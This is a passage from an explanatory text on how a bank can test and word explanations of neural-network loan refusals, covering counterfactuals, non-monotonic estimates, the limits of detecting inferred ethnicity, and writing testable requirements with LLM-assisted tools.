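*"Is the information about me right?"* An error could have caused the refusal, and the applicant may be the only person who can spot it. The explanation to try is the applicant's file, which the engineers check against the log as before. The bank can repeat the earlier test with known errors, comparing a plain list of the facts with one that uses feature attribution to mark those that mattered most. As long as the whole list is there, the marks don't have to be perfect, because a misplaced mark adds only a minute of checking. The bank gives an answer about the system, and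 keeps the marks if they help people find errors.

An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" wants to judge whether the refusal was reasonable and perhaps contest it. The candidate explanation is a short list of the factors that most raised the applicant's estimate compared with people the bank only just accepted. To check it, the engineers replace each of the 20 facts with a typical value from that group, first alone and then in pairs, which takes 210 runs. Suppose that replacing the debts lowers the estimate to 18 per cent, replacing the missed payments lowers it to 26, and nothing else has much effect. The bank can then base its answer on the model: "Compared with people we only just accepted, your debts raised your estimate most, followed by your missed payments." If replacing two unlisted facts together had brought the estimate below 20 per cent, the letter would have to mention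 them too.

This answer helps if applicants who receive it appeal on grounds relevant to the refusal more often than applicants who don't. The letter should keep this answer separate from advice about what to change.

For an applicant who asks, "What can I change before I apply again?", the candidate explanation is the counterfactual from earlier, £3,000 less debt. The engineers run the network 11 times, with debts from £0 to £5,000 in steps of £500. They include the smaller amounts because an applicant who pays off more than the letter suggests shouldn't be refused for it. If all 11 estimates are below 20 per cent, the bank can make a narrow claim: "If you had owed £5,000 or less and nothing else had been different, your estimate would have been below our limit. We may change our system before you apply again."

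The bank can test this sentence on refused applicants as described earlier. Other applicants will need a different sentence. Some have to change two things at once, and the letter should name both. If no possible change would have worked, the letter should say so.

*"Would a better-paid job help?"* The applicant earns £24,000 and is deciding whether to look for other work. The candidate is the estimate at several higher incomes:

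| Income | Estimate |
|---|---|
| £24,000 | 31% |
| £26,000 | 24% |
| £28,000 | 19% |
| £30,000 | 23% |
| £32,000 | 17% |

The table is faithful because it comes straight from the network. But an applicant who followed it would take a job at £28,000 and turn one down at £30,000, and no wording would make that useful. The bank should change the system. Its engineers can retrain the network so that a higher income never raises the estimate, or switch to a logistic regression, which avoids such reversals. Either way, they would have to measure the effect on accuracy. The bank could then truthfully say that a higher income lowers the estimate if everything else stays the same. It should also reassess the people it refused while using the faulty network.

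An applicant asks the bank, *"Did your system work out my ethnic background and use it against me?"* The applicant needs to know whether to complain of discrimination. The bank's records show that it never gave the network this information, but the network might have inferred it from other facts. The candidate explanation is a report by engineers who looked for such an inference inside the network. It fails the check because the circuit tests described earlier can't show whether the network made that inference and used it against the applicant.

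The narrower claim suggested earlier, "We found no sign of this", would be true, but the bank should try it on readers before using it, and ask them afterwards whether the network used the applicant's background. The right answer is that the bank doesn't know. If many readers say "no", the sentence has misled them. If the bank has suitable data, it can also compare how it treats different ethnic groups. That could reveal discrimination, but it wouldn't show what the network inferred about this applicant. The bank therefore has to say that it has no reliable answer:

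> We did not give our system your ethnic background, but we cannot tell you whether it inferred this from other facts and used it, because we have no test that could determine this.

The next sentence should explain how to get a review from someone who hasn't seen the estimate. A person can use that information even though the original question remains unanswered. The bank should also test the whole passage on readers.

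If many applicants ask this question, there is good reason to reconsider using the network. A logistic regression on the same facts has no intermediate step in which it could infer someone's background, though a fact such as the postcode could still be a proxy for that background.

### Writing the decision down so that someone can test it

The people who choose an explanation often aren't the ones who build it, so they have to write a requirement, a statement of what the software must do. The specialists at Daimler Truck showed how vague these requirements can be. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) offer a guideline for writing them in *From Quality Properties to Practice*. They collected possible properties of a good requirement from the literature and from interviews with three developers, asked 20 practitioners which were most useful, and kept ten.

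| Property | What the writer should do |
|---|---|
| Unambiguity | Use precise terms that allow only one reading |
| Clarity | Write short, active sentences |
| Understandability | Use plain language and avoid jargon |
| Verifiability | Give a measurable criterion |
| Readability | Keep the wording simple |
| Structuredness | Follow a template |
| Singularity | Cover one thing per requirement |
| Objectivity | Leave out judgements such as "good" |
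| Terminological clarity | Define the terms |
| Completeness | State who acts, what triggers the action, what the system does and what should result |

Clarity, understandability and readability are hard to tell apart, but the list is still a useful check. Suppose a manager at the bank writes: "The system should explain refusals clearly and suggest appropriate improvements." This contains two requirements, and nobody could test either of them. A better version of the second would be:

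> When the bank refuses an application, the letter states a debt limit, in steps of £500. This is the largest debt for which the network's estimate stays under 20 per cent at that debt and all smaller ones, if all other facts stay the same.

A separate requirement would cover applicants for whom no such amount exists.

The guideline also distinguishes three types of response. A direct reply answers one user, as the letter does. An in-app explanation is part of the software, like the clerk's dated list of facts. A system adaptation changes the software so that people no longer need the explanation, as when the engineers correct the effect of income. Choosing a type early reminds the team that some problems can be solved without more text.

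But a requirement can have all ten properties and still produce false explanations. "The letter lists four factors within two days of the refusal" is short, precise and testable, and the bank could satisfy it with any four factors. The practitioners had ranked correctness among the most important properties. Obaidi and colleagues left it out because the text of a requirement can't show whether it matches what the user needs. The bank therefore has to write the missing checks as requirements of their own:

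- Before the bank sends the letter, software runs the current network at the stated debt and at every lower step, and holds the letter back if any estimate is 20 per cent or more.
- In a trial with 200 refused applicants, half of whom receive the sentence about debt, those who receive it propose a change that would bring their estimate below 20 per cent at least 15 percentage points more often than the rest.

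Obaidi and colleagues also built a tool in which a language model drafts a requirement, scores it on the ten properties and suggests improvements. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell 23.5 per cent, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds, but some of the gain may be due to practice because everyone worked by hand first. Eighteen developers then compared the results and found no significant difference in how well written the requirements were or how much they would help with implementation, though such a small group could easily miss a modest difference.

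Participants had the guideline in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the guideline itself improves requirements. Saving 26 seconds is also minor compared with the time it takes to learn what applicants need. And the tool couldn't supply information missing from the user's complaint. One of its lowest-rated requirements was for explanations to make a mathematics app "easier to understand", but it didn't specify which part was confusing or when the explanations should appear.

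A similar tool can help practitioners write the explanations that users read. In *Writing Better Software Explanations* by Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues (2026), 17 users were significantly more satisfied with explanations that practitioners had written with the tool than with those written by hand. Their satisfaction is only weak evidence that the explanations were correct. The paper cites research in which people sometimes preferred a language model's wrong answers because they were well written.

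The bank could use such a tool to make its letters more readable, but someone has to check the new wording against the claim the engineers tested. The tool might well turn the sentence about debt into "Pay off £3,000 and we'll be able to offer you a loan," which sounds friendlier but is a promise the bank can't make.
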